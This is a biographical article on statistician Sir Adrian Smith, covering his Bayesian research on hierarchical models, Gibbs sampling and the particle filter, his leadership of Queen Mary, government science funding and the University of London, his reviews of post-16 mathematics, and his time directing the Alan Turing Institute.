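# Sir Adrian Smith: Bayesian statistician, Turing Institute director and Royal Society president

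## Education and work in Bayesian statistics

Sir Adrian Smith (born 1946) is a British statistician known for his work in Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to unknown quantities and revises those probabilities as data arrive. He did much to turn it from a philosophical position into something people could compute with. From 1998 he mostly ran institutions, including the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence) and the Royal Society (its national academy of sciences).

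| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1977–1990 | Professor of statistics and head of mathematics, University of Nottingham |
| 1990–1998 | Professor and head of mathematics, Imperial College London |
| 1998–2008 | Principal, Queen Mary, University of London |
| 2008–2012 | Director general for science and research (later for knowledge and innovation), UK government |
| 2012–2018 | Vice-chancellor, University of London |
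| 2018–2023 | Director and chief executive, Alan Turing Institute |
| 2020–2025 | President, Royal Society |

Smith read mathematics at Selwyn College, Cambridge. The university required an inflected language, but his small country grammar school discovered this late, and he had neither Latin nor Greek. He recalled in *My English teacher thought he could get me into RADA*, a 2014 interview with Statistics Views, that he learned enough Russian for an O-level in two or three months. He then took a doctorate at University College London under Dennis Lindley, a pioneer of Bayesian thinking in Britain. He finished in 1972 with a thesis on Bayesian inference for the linear model. Lindley later called him "the brightest student I've ever had".

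Smith also translated Bruno de Finetti's *Theory of Probability* into English with Antonio Machi, which took him about a year. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, held that a probability is a person's degree of belief and that there is no "true" probability in the world to measure. Smith told Statistics Views that this translation was the big influence on him as a young researcher, and one of de Finetti's ideas, exchangeability, is central to Smith's first important paper.

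### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian begins with a prior distribution, meaning the probabilities given to an unknown quantity before the data. Each possible value then gets multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that value were the right one. Rescale so that everything adds up to one, and the result is the posterior distribution:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

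Suppose 1 person in 100 carries a disease, and a test comes up positive for 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 people there are 10 carriers, 9 of whom test positive, and 990 non-carriers, 99 of whom also test positive. So a person with a positive result has a 9 in 108 chance of carrying the disease, or about 8 per cent. That 8 per cent is the prior probability for the next test. If the two tests' errors are independent, a second positive result raises the figure to 45 per cent.

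The orthodox statistics of Smith's student years treated an unknown quantity as a fixed number and judged a method by how well it would perform over many repeated samples. Bayesians had to explain where their priors came from, and for any model of realistic size they also had to compute very difficult integrals. Smith's papers addressed both problems.

### Lindley and Smith, 1972: borrowing strength between groups

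*Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, by Lindley and Smith, was read to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1971 and published the next year. It applied Bayesian methods to the linear model, a standard model in statistics. Lindley and Smith wrote that they adopted the Bayesian position because "we know of no reasoned argument against" it.

When a field trial compares many varieties of a crop, or a study compares exam results from many schools, the usual method, least squares, estimates each group's mean from that group's data alone. Lindley and Smith asked what a person believes about the groups before seeing the data. If nothing distinguishes one group from another, shuffling the labels should leave those beliefs unchanged. This property is called exchangeability, and one natural way to express it is to treat the true group means as random draws from a common distribution. The result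 is a hierarchical model, in which the data vary around the group means and the group means vary around an overall mean.

When both layers are normal (bell-shaped), and little is known in advance about the overall mean, the posterior estimate for group i is

estimate = (yᵢ/σ² + ȳ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here yᵢ is the group's average, ȳ is the overall mean, σ² is the variance of the group's average around its true value, and τ² is the variance of the true group means. The estimate weights yᵢ and ȳ in proportion to their precision, so it moves a long way towards the overall mean for a noisy group and hardly moves for a well-measured one.

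If each group has 4 observations, and the variance is 16 within groups and 4 between them, a group's average has variance 16/4 = 4. This equals the variance between groups, so the group's average and the overall mean get equal weight. A group averaging 70 when the overall mean is 60 gets an estimate of 65. With one observation the estimate would be 62, and with 16 it would be 68.

Lindley and Smith also tried to persuade non-Bayesians. They showed that the pulled-in estimates have a lower average squared error than the plain group averages unless the variance of the true means exceeds 2τ² + σ². In the example, that threshold is 12, while the variance assumed in the model is 4. They added that they did not take such justifications very seriously, since the general case for Bayesian methods was enough for them.

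Melvin Novick and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on test scores and grades from 22 American colleges, with between 105 and 739 students at each. They fitted equations to the 1968 students' data and used them to predict the 1969 students' grades. With all the data, the mean squared error was 0.5596 for least squares and 0.5502 for the Bayesian method, a gain of under 2 per cent. With a random quarter of the data, the errors were 0.6208 and 0.5603, so the Bayesian method did almost as well with a quarter of the data as least squares did with all of it. Lindley and Smith warned against building much on this one study, but it is the kind of result one would expect, because sharing information between groups helps most when each group has little of its own.

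Critics questioned the assumption of exchangeability. In the printed discussion, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked, "Is it 'practically realistic' to use an exchangeable prior?" According to *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, statisticians of the time saw pooling data across groups as a big step that needed a strong substantive reason. Part of this worry is unfounded, because the model does not assume that the groups are equal. The more the groups vary, the less it pools their data, and if they vary a lot it hardly pools at all. The rest of the worry is sound, and Lindley and Smith had raised it themselves. If some varieties in a trial are controls and others are experimental, nobody should treat them all as interchangeable, though one might do so within each set. John Nelder, of the Rothamsted agricultural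 station, welcomed the paper and said that one need not be a Bayesian to use its ideas.

The variances were a harder problem, because the formula takes σ² and τ² as known and in practice they never are. A proper Bayesian treatment gives them priors too and averages over every value they might take, which leads to integrals with no closed form. Lindley and Smith instead used the single most probable values, recalculating the means and updating the variances in turn until the values stopped changing. This gave estimates but no measure of how precise they were.

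### Gelfand and Smith, 1990: sampling in place of integration

Learning about one unknown in a Bayesian model requires averaging over all the others. With one or two others, a computer can do this by summing over a grid of possible values. But the 22-college problem has 5 coefficients for each college, or 110 unknowns before counting variances, and a grid with ten points for each unknown would need 10¹¹⁰ evaluations. Walsh (2004) calls this kind of high-dimensional integration a major limitation on the wider use of Bayesian methods. Smith and several colleagues had spent much of the 1980s on numerical approximations, which worked but required expertise and sometimes special software.

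Alan Gelfand, an American statistician, came to Nottingham on sabbatical to try that software. There he and Smith found a paper on the Gibbs sampler by Stuart and Donald Geman, which "opened up the world", Gelfand told Oliver in *It's important for Statistics to maintain its identity*. It led to Gelfand and Smith's 1990 paper, *Sampling-Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities*.

The Gibbs sampler draws random values from a complicated distribution by handling one unknown at a time. Each unknown starts with an initial value. The sampler then redraws each one in turn from its distribution given the current values of the rest, and repeats this cycle many times. Under mild conditions, the draws end up distributed as if they came from the full joint distribution. Each unknown can then be studied from its own draws alone, without any integration.

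Two standard normal variables X and Y with correlation 0.6 make a small enough case to follow by hand. Given Y, X is normal with mean 0.6Y and variance 0.64 (a standard deviation of 0.8), and the same holds the other way round. Begin from a deliberately silly value, Y = 5, which is five standard deviations out. One possible run goes like this:

| Cycle | Mean for X | X drawn | Mean for Y | Y drawn |
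|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.36 | −0.36 | −0.22 | −0.54 |

After three cycles the values are already in the region where the two variables usually lie. On average, each cycle multiplies the effect of the starting point by 0.36 (0.6 squared), so after ten cycles a start at 5 shifts the expected value of Y by about 0.0002. Once the early draws are discarded, a histogram of the remaining X values will approach the standard normal curve. Gelfand and Smith recommended a better method than the histogram, which is to take the normal curve for X given each Y kept at the end of a run and average these curves.

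The method also completes the work that the 1972 paper left unfinished. In the earlier example of groups with means around 60, the variances can now be treated as unknown. One Gibbs step uses the old shrinkage formula to draw a group's true mean given everything else. With the current variances at 16 and 4 and the overall mean at 60, the group that averaged 70 gets a draw from a normal distribution with mean 65 and variance 2. Further steps redraw the overall mean and the two variances from standard distributions. Over thousands of cycles, the sampled variances cover their plausible range, so the draws for each group reflect that uncertainty.

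Very little of the method was new. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues at Los Alamos had published the first Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm in 1953. MCMC methods compute with a long chain of random samples, each depending on the one before. W. K. Hastings generalised the algorithm for statisticians in 1970, and one of his examples updated a single component at a time, which is essentially Gibbs sampling. The Gemans named the Gibbs sampler in 1984, proved that it converges and used it to restore images. Martin Tanner and Wing Hung Wong published a closely related method, data augmentation, in 1987. Gelfand and Smith credited Hastings, the Gemans, and Tanner and Wong in the published paper. They seem to have added the credit to Hastings late, since *Sampling Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities* (Gelfand and Smith, 1989), a Stanford technical report with the first version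 of the work, introduced the Gibbs sampler without mentioning him.

In their 1990 paper, Gelfand and Smith showed that Tanner and Wong's scheme and the Gibbs sampler become equivalent when the only distributions one can sample from are those of each unknown given all the rest. Their larger contribution was to demonstrate the approach on models that working statisticians used every day, such as hierarchical models, missing data and variance components. They wrote out the distributions one would need to sample for these models, and most were textbook ones. The attraction of sampling was that non-experts could do it, and Gelfand and Smith did not claim that it was faster than expert numerical work.

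Robert and Casella (2011), in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, call the paper the real starting point for heavy use of MCMC by mainstream statisticians. They remember the shock when Smith presented the general method at a workshop in Sherbrooke, Québec, in June 1989. They say Tanner and Wong had essentially the same ingredients, but the name "data augmentation" suggested that the method applied only to missing data, and the mathematics behind it put people off. Robert and Rousseau (2023), in *A special issue on Bayesian inference*, describe 1990 as the generally accepted birth date of modern MCMC.

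Both accounts come from sympathetic writers. Christian Robert helped write both, and Casella chaired a session at the February 1991 conference in Ohio that Gelfand, Prem Goel and Smith organised on the new methods. Some evidence also points the other way. Robert and Casella note that work on BUGS, the software that later let ordinary researchers run Gibbs samplers, began before the 1990 paper and grew out of the Gemans' work and artificial intelligence research. Gelfand and Smith acknowledged related independent work by David Clayton. Statisticians would probably have arrived at MCMC within a few years anyway. But the historians' judgement holds up well as a claim about adoption, because the components had been available since 1984 at the latest and most statisticians began using them only after 1990.

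The argument for Bayesian statistics also changed. Lindley had predicted a Bayesian twenty-first century because he thought people would recognize that the approach was right. Gelfand told Oliver that people adopted it because they could suddenly fit models they couldn't fit before.

Gelfand and Smith said at the outset that Gibbs sampling converges slowly when there are very many variables. Strong correlation slows it even with two. If the correlation in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.6, about 82 per cent of the starting error would remain after ten cycles. James Hobert and Casella documented another problem in 1996. A user can choose conditional distributions that look reasonable but belong to no joint distribution, so the chain has nothing to converge to. High-dimensional problems can remain hard even when the posterior has a single peak. Robert and Rousseau describe a 2023 result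 by Richard Nickl and co-authors on one such model, in which MCMC algorithms that move in small steps need a time that grows exponentially with the dimension to find the peak.

### Gordon, Salmond and Smith, 1993: tracking a moving target

A Gibbs sampler works on a fixed batch of data, so using one to track a moving target by radar would mean restarting the computation with each new measurement, every second or so. The standard tool for tracking was the Kalman filter, which gives an exact answer when the motion and the measurements follow linear equations with normal noise. For other cases, engineers used the extended Kalman filter, which replaces nonlinear equations with linear approximations and approximates the answer with a normal distribution.

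Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, proposed carrying a cloud of random guesses instead. Neil Gordon and David Salmond worked at the Defence Research Agency in Farnborough, and Smith was by then at Imperial. They called the method the bootstrap filter; it is now better known as the particle filter. Each time step has three parts:

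1. Propagate. Move every guess forward according to the model of the motion, adding a fresh random disturbance to each.
2. Weight. When the measurement arrives, score each guess by how probable the measurement would be if that guess were correct.
3. Resample. Draw a new set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, choosing each guess with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose four guesses put a target at 2, 4, 5 and 9, and the measurement indicates a position near 4.5. The weights might be 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and a new set drawn using those weights might be 4, 4, 5 and 5. At the next step, random disturbances separate the duplicates. The method does not require linear models or normally distributed errors, only that the user can simulate the motion and calculate the weights.

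The paper has two simulated tests. One is a standard awkward case from the literature, in which a single number jumps about according to

xₖ = 0.5xₖ₋₁ + 25xₖ₋₁/(1 + xₖ₋₁²) + 8cos(1.2(k − 1)) + noise

and the observer sees only x²/20 plus noise. Squaring destroys the sign, so the right answer often has two peaks, one positive and one negative. Over 50 steps the true value fell inside the extended Kalman filter's 95 per cent region only about 30 per cent of the time. The bootstrap filter, with 500 samples, missed at a couple of steps, and larger samples gave indistinguishable results.

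The other test was closer to practical use. A target flew past a fixed observer who could measure its direction but not its distance, and the filter had to estimate the target's position and velocity in a plane from 24 bearings. With 4,000 samples, the bootstrap estimate quickly converged on the target's track. The extended Kalman filter's estimate drifted away, and its stated error margins were far too narrow.

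Gordon and colleagues conceded that they had applied the extended Kalman filter naively and that a version in modified polar coordinates might have done better. They also modified their own filter for the tracking test. Resampling tends to leave many copies of a few samples, and if the motion has no noise, all the samples can collapse to a single value. To prevent this, they jittered the samples and used the next measurement to reject very unlikely ones, discarding about 100,000 at some steps as the target passed. They called these fixes "somewhat ad hoc" and could offer no rule for how many samples a problem needs, except that the number should normally rise quickly with the dimension. Each test also used only one simulated track. The paper shows convincingly that the method can work where the extended Kalman filter fails, but it doesn't establish how large the advantage is.

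Others came very close to the same idea. In *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, Johansen (2024) points to a 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty that made essentially the same proposal without spelling out an algorithm, and to technical reports by Pierre Del Moral and co-authors from 1992 and 1993. By September 2023, Google Scholar showed 46 citations for Stewart and McCarty, 44 for the Del Moral reports and 11,029 for the 1993 paper by Gordon, Salmond and Smith. In a survey written more than a decade after the 1993 paper, Cappé, Godsill and Moulines report that people commonly regard it as the first modern method of its type. Its influence seems to owe a lot to an algorithm that an engineer could program in an afternoon. Johansen lists uses including air traffic control, Mars rover navigation, robot mapping, econometrics, battery monitoring and brain imaging.

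### Books, students and honours

Smith's best-known book is *Bayesian Theory* (1994), written with José Bernardo, which builds statistical inference up from the theory of rational decisions. Robert and Rousseau compare it to the work of Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from its foundations. Earlier, in the mid-1980s, Smith wrote *Statistical Analysis of Finite Mixtures* with Michael Titterington and Udi Makov. A finite mixture is a set of data from several populations that doesn't record which population each observation came from. For example, a statistician might have the lengths of fish of several unknown ages and have to work out the age groups from the lengths alone. Such models were hard to fit when the book came out, but a few years later they became a natural use for Gibbs sampling.

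His doctoral students included David Spiegelhalter, Mike West and Chris Holmes. West spoke at the 1991 Ohio conference, and Holmes co-authored a 2002 book with Smith on Bayesian classification and regression.

The Royal Statistical Society awarded Smith its Guy Medal in bronze (1977), silver (1993) and gold (2016), and he was its president from 1995 to 1997. Spiegelhalter also holds the gold medal, according to the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute's *Statistician Sir Adrian Smith elected as Royal Society President*. The Royal Society elected Smith a Fellow in 2001, praising his monographs and his influence on monitoring tools for clinicians. He was knighted in the 2011 New Year Honours and has honorary doctorates from Plymouth, Loughborough, City, Queen Mary, the University of London, Ohio State and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. In 2023 the Royal Society's journal *Philosophical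 Transactions A* dedicated an issue on Bayesian inference to him. He was the society's president at the time, which may have made the dedication easier to agree on, but the articles, including one by Holmes and Stephen Walker on exchangeability, are original research on problems he helped open up.

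## Universities, government and mathematics after 16

Smith advised the government for many years before he worked for it. From 1982 to 1987 he advised the Ministry of Defence on operational analysis, the use of mathematical models to compare military options, and from 1991 to 1998 he was statistical adviser to the Nuclear Waste Inspectorate. Buying military equipment and burying nuclear waste both involve complicated systems that nobody can predict with confidence, and his job was to put numbers on the uncertainty and explain them. He told Statistics Views that he took "a kind of joy" in working on subjects far from his own, but he didn't name any decision that his advice had changed.

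### Queen Mary, 1998–2008

Queen Mary is a University of London college in the East End. In the decade before Smith became principal, it merged with Westfield College and two medical schools and roughly quadrupled in size. Hodges (2004), in *The hunk and Queen Mary*, put its annual deficit around the turn of the millennium at £3.5 million, much of it from the medical school.

Smith's most contested decision was to cut the medical school's staff. In May 2000 the college expected 80 redundancies there, according to Times Higher Education's *Med schools worst hit by job threats* (2000), and the Association of University Teachers promised to fight any compulsory ones. In the 2001 research assessment exercise, a periodic grading of university research that helped to determine funding, the school then earned grades that would have brought it 44 per cent more money if the government had paid for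 the results in full. Instead its research funding fell by 36 per cent and its predicted deficit rose from £2 million to £4.6 million, Times Higher Education reported in March 2002.

Smith emailed staff on the last Friday before the Easter break to say that "a potential redundancy situation now exists". The union called this "utterly premature" and complained that he hadn't talked to staff first. He replied that the cut affected research, not teaching or clinical work, and that the National Health Service was short of staff and would love to have them. Just over 100 people left. Some went to the health service and others became full-time teachers.

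By 2004 the college had annual surpluses of £3.5 million to £5 million, and applications had risen 36 per cent in three years. It had also given up undergraduate chemistry, after the department lost its government research funding because of a poor research grade. Smith told Hodges that a college could not sustain subjects that ran deficits, but he also wanted the government to act before chemistry disappeared from too many universities. The two positions are consistent, since a closure that makes sense for one college can harm the country if many colleges do the same.

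The results of the next research assessment came out in December 2008, a few months after Smith had left. Times Higher Education's *The rise and fall of research powers* (2009) placed Queen Mary 13th in the country, up from 48th in 2001, and the acting principal, Philip Ogden, said Smith had "played a tremendous role". Queen Mary, University of London's *Research Assessment Exercise 2008* placed the medical school among the top four for research quality. The jump in rank may overstate the college's improvement, because the grading system had changed since 2001 and the table ranked the quality of the work submitted, so a college could gain by leaving weaker researchers out. Ogden said only that the share of staff submitted was "fairly high". But Queen Mary entered 687 people in 29 subjects, so a few strong departments can't account for the rise.

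### Director general, 2008–2012

Smith took up the post of director general for science and research in September 2008 at the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills, which became part of the new Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS) in June 2009. A director general is a senior civil servant who reports to the permanent secretary, a department's top official. Smith oversaw the division of the science budget, then £3.4 billion a year, and served as the department's chief scientific adviser, according to Times Higher Education's *Juggling practice* (2008).

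In *Foundation Debate* (2010), a talk at the Royal Society, Smith gave a simplified breakdown of £6 billion in funding for science and research. The research councils, the public bodies that fund particular fields, received £4 billion. They spent half of it on institutes, large facilities and international subscriptions, and the other half on university projects and research students. English universities received the remaining £2 billion as block grants that depended on the quality of their research.

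The coalition government that took office in May 2010 planned deep cuts in public spending. Smith asked the Royal Society how cuts of various sizes would affect research. The Royal Society replied in July that a budget frozen in cash terms would be "painful but manageable", a 10 per cent cut would be damaging, and a 20 per cent cut would be "irreversibly catastrophic". In October the chancellor, George Osborne, froze the science budget at £4.6 billion a year for four years.

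Several accounts give Smith some of the credit. BBC News' *'Vital' science spared deep cuts* lists him with the business secretary Vince Cable, the science minister David Willetts and the chief scientific adviser John Beddington as four people who argued strongly for science within government. A letter to Smith that November, the Council for Science and Technology's *Science and Research Consultation* (2010), expressed admiration for his "leadership role and negotiating skills". Beddington, who co-signed it, had seen the negotiations but had also been on Smith's side in them. Smith clearly mattered, but nobody has separated his influence from that of Cable and Willetts, who wanted the same result.

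The settlement was less generous than it sounded. The BBC reported that inflation would turn the freeze into a real cut of just under 10 per cent. The government had also redefined the science budget to exclude capital spending on buildings and equipment, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Public Funding of UK Science and Engineering*. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, the Campaign estimated the real-terms cut at 14.4 per cent by 2014–15. Its director, Imran Khan, said people should compare British science with science in the United States and Germany, where budgets were growing, and not with the rest of Whitehall. His comparison is the right one for judging how British science would fare, but Smith and his allies negotiated well by the better standard for their efforts, which is how the rest of Whitehall did.

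Within weeks Smith nearly lost his job in a reorganisation. BIS planned to merge his post with two others, covering higher education and innovation, and would not guarantee that the new director general would have any experience of science. Beddington expressed "deep regret" that nobody had consulted him, and a House of Lords committee wrote to the prime minister to ask for a senior scientist. Jump (2010) reported in *Peer relief* that the row ended when BIS gave Smith the larger job.

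Smith later explained his view of research funding to Statistics Views. Governments spend taxpayers' money on research because they want it to solve economic, social and medical problems, but the benefits can take decades and nobody can schedule them. He said it is easy to argue for seeking a cure for cancer, but "completely mad" to promise one by a given date. But if research produced nothing for hundreds of years, the next few generations of taxpayers might reasonably feel cheated. He favoured funding a broad portfolio, finding the best people with a sense of where the interesting problems are, and letting them get on with it. Much of the work will lead nowhere, but usually nobody can tell which part until afterwards.

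MCMC, from his own field, is a good example, since it took nearly forty years to come into wide use among statisticians. The argument is strong against demanding quick results, but it helps a minister much less in deciding how large the budget should be, or when to stop funding a line of work that hasn't paid off.

### The University of London, 2012–2018

The University of London is a federation of self-governing colleges and had 18 of them when Smith became vice-chancellor. The central university provides shared services such as libraries and careers advice, runs a group of research institutes and offers degrees by distance learning. In 2015 it had about 54,000 distance students in 180 countries and aimed to have 70,000 by 2019, according to Times Higher Education's *University of London vice-chancellor heralds 'HE innovator'* (2015). City University London was due to join in 2016. Smith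 said the powerful centre that once controlled the colleges had long since disappeared.

Two disputes took up much of his first three years. In May 2013 the heads of the colleges voted to close the University of London Union, which served students across the federation. According to Grove (2013), in *ULU is dead; long live the University of London?*, a review had found that the colleges' own unions now met nearly all their students' needs. The union's president, Michael Chessum, saw the vote as a sign that some college heads weren't serious about keeping the university going.

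On 4 December students occupied Senate House, the university's headquarters, to protest against the closure and the treatment of outsourced cleaning and catering staff. The university obtained an injunction banning "occupational protest" in and around its Bloomsbury campus for six months, and police arrested 41 people during the eviction and the protests that followed. More than 1,200 people signed a petition against the ban, as Times Higher Education's *Hundreds sign petition against 'draconian' protest ban* (2013) reported. Len McCluskey, leader of the Unite trade union, accused some vice-chancellors of using "macho tactics to crush dissent".

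Smith replied in a letter to staff that the occupiers had trapped people in their offices for four hours and blocked fire exits to bring in the police and get headlines (Times Higher Education, *University of London v-c steps into student protests row*, 2013). He told Garner that only a minority were aggressive, and called the claim that the university was denying students a democratic voice "gibberish" (*Students 'aggressive and intimidatory', says university vice-chancellor*, 2013). Students said that any violence on their side was a response to police violence.

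Blocked fire exits are a good reason to clear a building, but a much weaker reason to ban sit-ins across a whole campus for six months. In his replies, Smith said more about clearing the building than about the ban. The ban still allowed ordinary demonstrations, and hundreds of students held one on 11 December. It was largely peaceful, with no uniformed police there.

Smith inherited the other dispute, which was over the Warburg Institute, a centre for Renaissance studies that grew out of a library moved from Hamburg in 1933 to escape the Nazis. Under a 1944 trust deed the university had promised to keep it "adequately equipped and staffed as an independent unit". In 2007–08, five years before Smith arrived, the university raised the institute's annual charge for space from about £8,000 to £643,000. In 2014 a High Court judge ruled that the university could not make such charges and had to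 fund the institute.

Both sides claimed victory. Smith said he was "delighted" with the clarification, according to Times Higher Education's *Warburg Institute court judgment handed down* (2014), and the university said it had won almost every point it cared about. It did win some points, including its right to the government block grant, but it lost on the charges, which had been at the centre of the quarrel. Smith admitted to Bailey (2014), in *Warburg 'safe' after legal ruling*, that the university's legal costs of several hundred thousand pounds were "serious".

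From September 2012 Smith also spent a day a week as deputy chair of the UK Statistics Authority, the independent body that oversees official statistics. He had briefly been a deputy chair there in 2008, before he joined the civil service. This time he chaired the board that supervised the Office for National Statistics, where current debates included how to measure inflation and migration.

### Mathematics to 18

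English pupils take GCSE exams at 16, and those on the academic route then usually choose three or four subjects for A-level. They can drop mathematics at that point, and most do. Smith spent more than twenty years trying to change this.

Smith first led a government inquiry into mathematics education after 14, while he was principal of Queen Mary. In *Making Mathematics Count* (2004), he found that fewer than 10 per cent of young people in England continued with mathematics after 16. He identified three problems: too few specialist teachers, courses and exams that suited neither students nor employers, and too little training and support for existing teachers.

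The teacher shortage was the most serious problem. English state secondary schools lacked about 3,400 specialist mathematics teachers, and over 30 per cent of the people teaching the subject had no qualification in it beyond A-level. Filling the gap would have taken more than 40 per cent of the UK's mathematics graduates every year for several years. Smith also found that about a quarter of the teachers qualified to teach mathematics were doing other work in their schools.

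The exams made things worse. Smith called it "perverse" that schools entered 30 per cent of pupils for a lower tier of GCSE mathematics in which the best possible grade was a D, when the public regarded a C as the pass mark. He also called the 2000 reform of A-levels a "disaster" for the subject. Little more than 70 per cent of students passed the new first-year exam in mathematics, compared with over 90 per cent in many other subjects, and entries fell by about 20 per cent.

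Smith recommended higher pay for mathematics teachers, a senior official in charge of the subject, a two-tier GCSE in place of the three-tier one, and a national centre to train teachers. He also proposed moving much of the teaching of statistics out of mathematics lessons and into subjects such as biology and geography. He argued that statistics and data handling took up a quarter of the GCSE mathematics timetable, and that pupils needed that time to practise basic methods.

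The government accepted much of this. It agreed to appoint an official for mathematics and raised the bonus for new mathematics teachers from £4,000 to £5,000. It later set up the national centre and redesigned the GCSE. By 2016 mathematics was the most popular A-level, and entries had risen 77 per cent since 2004. Part of that rise was a recovery from the fall after the 2000 reform. If entries in 2004 were still 20 per cent below their pre-reform level, a 77 per cent rise would put them about 42 per cent above it.

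In March 2016 the Treasury and the Department for Education asked Smith to consider whether all students should continue with some mathematics until 18. In *Report of Professor Sir Adrian Smith's review of post-16 mathematics* (2017), he found that almost three quarters of students with a good GCSE grade in mathematics still dropped it. Among those with an A, 70 per cent of boys but only 50 per cent of girls took it at A-level or AS-level (a shorter course). In his talk *Mathematical/Quantitative Skills* (2017), he compared England with Japan, Korea and Sweden, where at least 95 per cent of upper-secondary students took some mathematics, and with France and Germany, where more than 80 per cent did.

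Many students started university without the mathematics their degrees required. About 135,000 students a year started degrees with a medium mathematical demand, such as business or biology, and only a quarter of them had a mathematics qualification at A-level standard. Another 33,000 started degrees with a high demand, and a third of them had no such qualification. If all of these students had taken the mathematics they needed, about 112,000 more would have studied it each year, more than double the existing number.

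Few of these students needed a full A-level. Smith put much of his hope in core maths, a smaller course focused on using mathematics and statistics, introduced in 2014 for students with a good GCSE grade. He wanted every student on an academic route to have access to it and suggested paying schools extra to offer it.

He also recommended that the government aim to have all 16- to 18-year-olds studying mathematics within ten years, but he rejected making it compulsory "at this stage". Many schools and colleges did not offer suitable courses, there were too few teachers, and nobody knew when there would be enough. Funding was also short. The basic rate of £4,000 a year for each full-time student aged 16 or 17 paid for about 20 hours of teaching a week, compared with 28 in Norway.

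England already had a limited form of compulsory mathematics after 16. From 2014, students who had missed a grade C in GCSE mathematics had to keep studying it, or their college lost funding for them. Many more of them eventually passed, but the pass rate fell as entries rose, and many failed again. At Chichester College, staffing costs for compulsory mathematics and English rose from about £315,000 to £446,000 in two years, and these and other funding pressures led the college to reduce teaching time on students' main courses. Students who have already failed are harder to teach than those who passed and lost interest, so this experience doesn't prove that compulsory mathematics for everyone would go badly. But it shows that making a subject compulsory doesn't produce the teachers for it, and that other subjects may lose teaching time.

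Smith asked the government to rethink the resit rule. Burke reports in *Smith review calls for rethink on GCSE maths resit policy* that the Department for Education quickly refused. Frank Kelly, who chaired the Royal Society's committee on mathematics education, supported Smith on the larger question. Kelly said in the Royal Society (2017) response that even with political will the country did not yet have the means.

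As president of the Royal Society, Smith said in his *Anniversary Day Address 2022* that A-levels were "no longer fit for purpose". He called for a baccalaureate, a broader qualification in which students would continue with both mathematics and science to 18. This went further than his 2017 review, in which he had wanted students to choose mathematics and had put the supply of courses and teachers first. A system in which everyone studies mathematics to 18 is hard to distinguish from compulsion. Smith admitted in the same speech that the change would take time and need more specialist science teachers, but he did not explain where the teachers would come from.

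Rishi Sunak, who had become prime minister a month before that speech, later committed his government to having pupils study mathematics until 18. Smith thought this a real breakthrough, but the policy didn't outlast Sunak's government, which lost power in July 2024.

Meanwhile, the Royal Society's Mathematical Futures board, led by the mathematician Martin Taylor, proposed teaching mathematics together with statistics, data science and computing, through practical problems. In his *Anniversary Day Address 2024*, Smith listed some of the board's main recommendations, including a review of mathematics in primary schools, new ways to assess everyday numeracy, and a major programme of teacher training. He also called the resit rule "damaging" and complained that most schools still did not offer core maths, ten years after its introduction.

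In the same speech, Smith warned that the first call for evidence from the new Labour government's curriculum review lacked ambition. A year later, in his *Anniversary Day Address 2025*, he said that the finished review was "not at all ambitious" and had wasted an opportunity. He added that the commitment to mathematics to 18 seemed to have been "consigned to the history books". About 150,000 A-level students a year were still leaving school with little or no mathematics after 16. The ten-year period he had proposed in 2017 ends in 2027, and most students due to finish their A-levels that summer had already chosen their subjects when he spoke.

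## The Alan Turing Institute and his views on AI risk

In September 2018 Smith left the University of London to become director and chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) had founded it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). It began as the national institute for data science and added artificial intelligence to its remit in 2017. According to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the council's core grant was £15 million a year, which paid for rent, administration and part of the research. The rest of the institute's funding came from other grants, government contracts and partners such as HSBC, Roche and the Ministry of Defence.

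The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Adrian Smith appointed to lead UK's Alan Turing Institute* quotes the Turing Institute's chair, Howard Covington, praising Smith's academic record and his experience of "working with and within government". Smith said he wanted the UK to take full advantage of data science and AI, in business and in society. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, said in its *Former RSS president appointed director of Alan Turing Institute* that he hoped the appointment would keep statistics central to the Turing Institute's work.

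### The institute under Smith

Three months after Smith arrived, the government announced £48 million for two research programmes that the institute would help to lead, according to the University of Southampton's *£48 million funding boost to spearhead new research* (2018). The larger, AI for Science and Government, had a budget of £38.8 million from 2018 to 2023, according to *AI and Data Science for Engineering, Health and Government (ASG)* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils. That leaves about £9 million for the other, *Living with Machines*. In that programme, the institute and the British Library used AI to study the industrial revolution through old newspapers, maps and census records. Much of the planning must have happened before Smith came, so he deserves more credit for running these programmes than for winning them.

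AI for Science and Government covered personalised medicine, the natural sciences, public policy and digital twins, which are computer models that use real data to simulate a physical system such as an energy grid. In his closing report, in the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023), Smith counted more than 400 researchers, 200 partner organisations and 600 papers and policy reports. Those numbers measure activity, and the individual projects are better evidence of results. For example, the Office for National Statistics built an annual index of England's health from over 50 indicators, and changed how it weighted them after the institute's researchers checked the method. Elsewhere in the institute, Project Bluebird worked with the national air traffic service to develop an AI system to control a section of airspace, and IceNet forecast Arctic sea ice six months ahead with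 about 2,000 times less computing than traditional methods.

The institute's work on AI ethics probably had the widest reach. In 2019 it published guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector, and a dozen government departments put it into practice. It followed this in 2020 with guidance on how organisations should explain decisions they make with AI. By 2023 more than 100 public bodies had approached its public policy programme, which had started a few months before Smith arrived. In October 2022 the institute launched the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. The hub keeps a searchable database of over 300 technical standards for AI and helps regulators use them.

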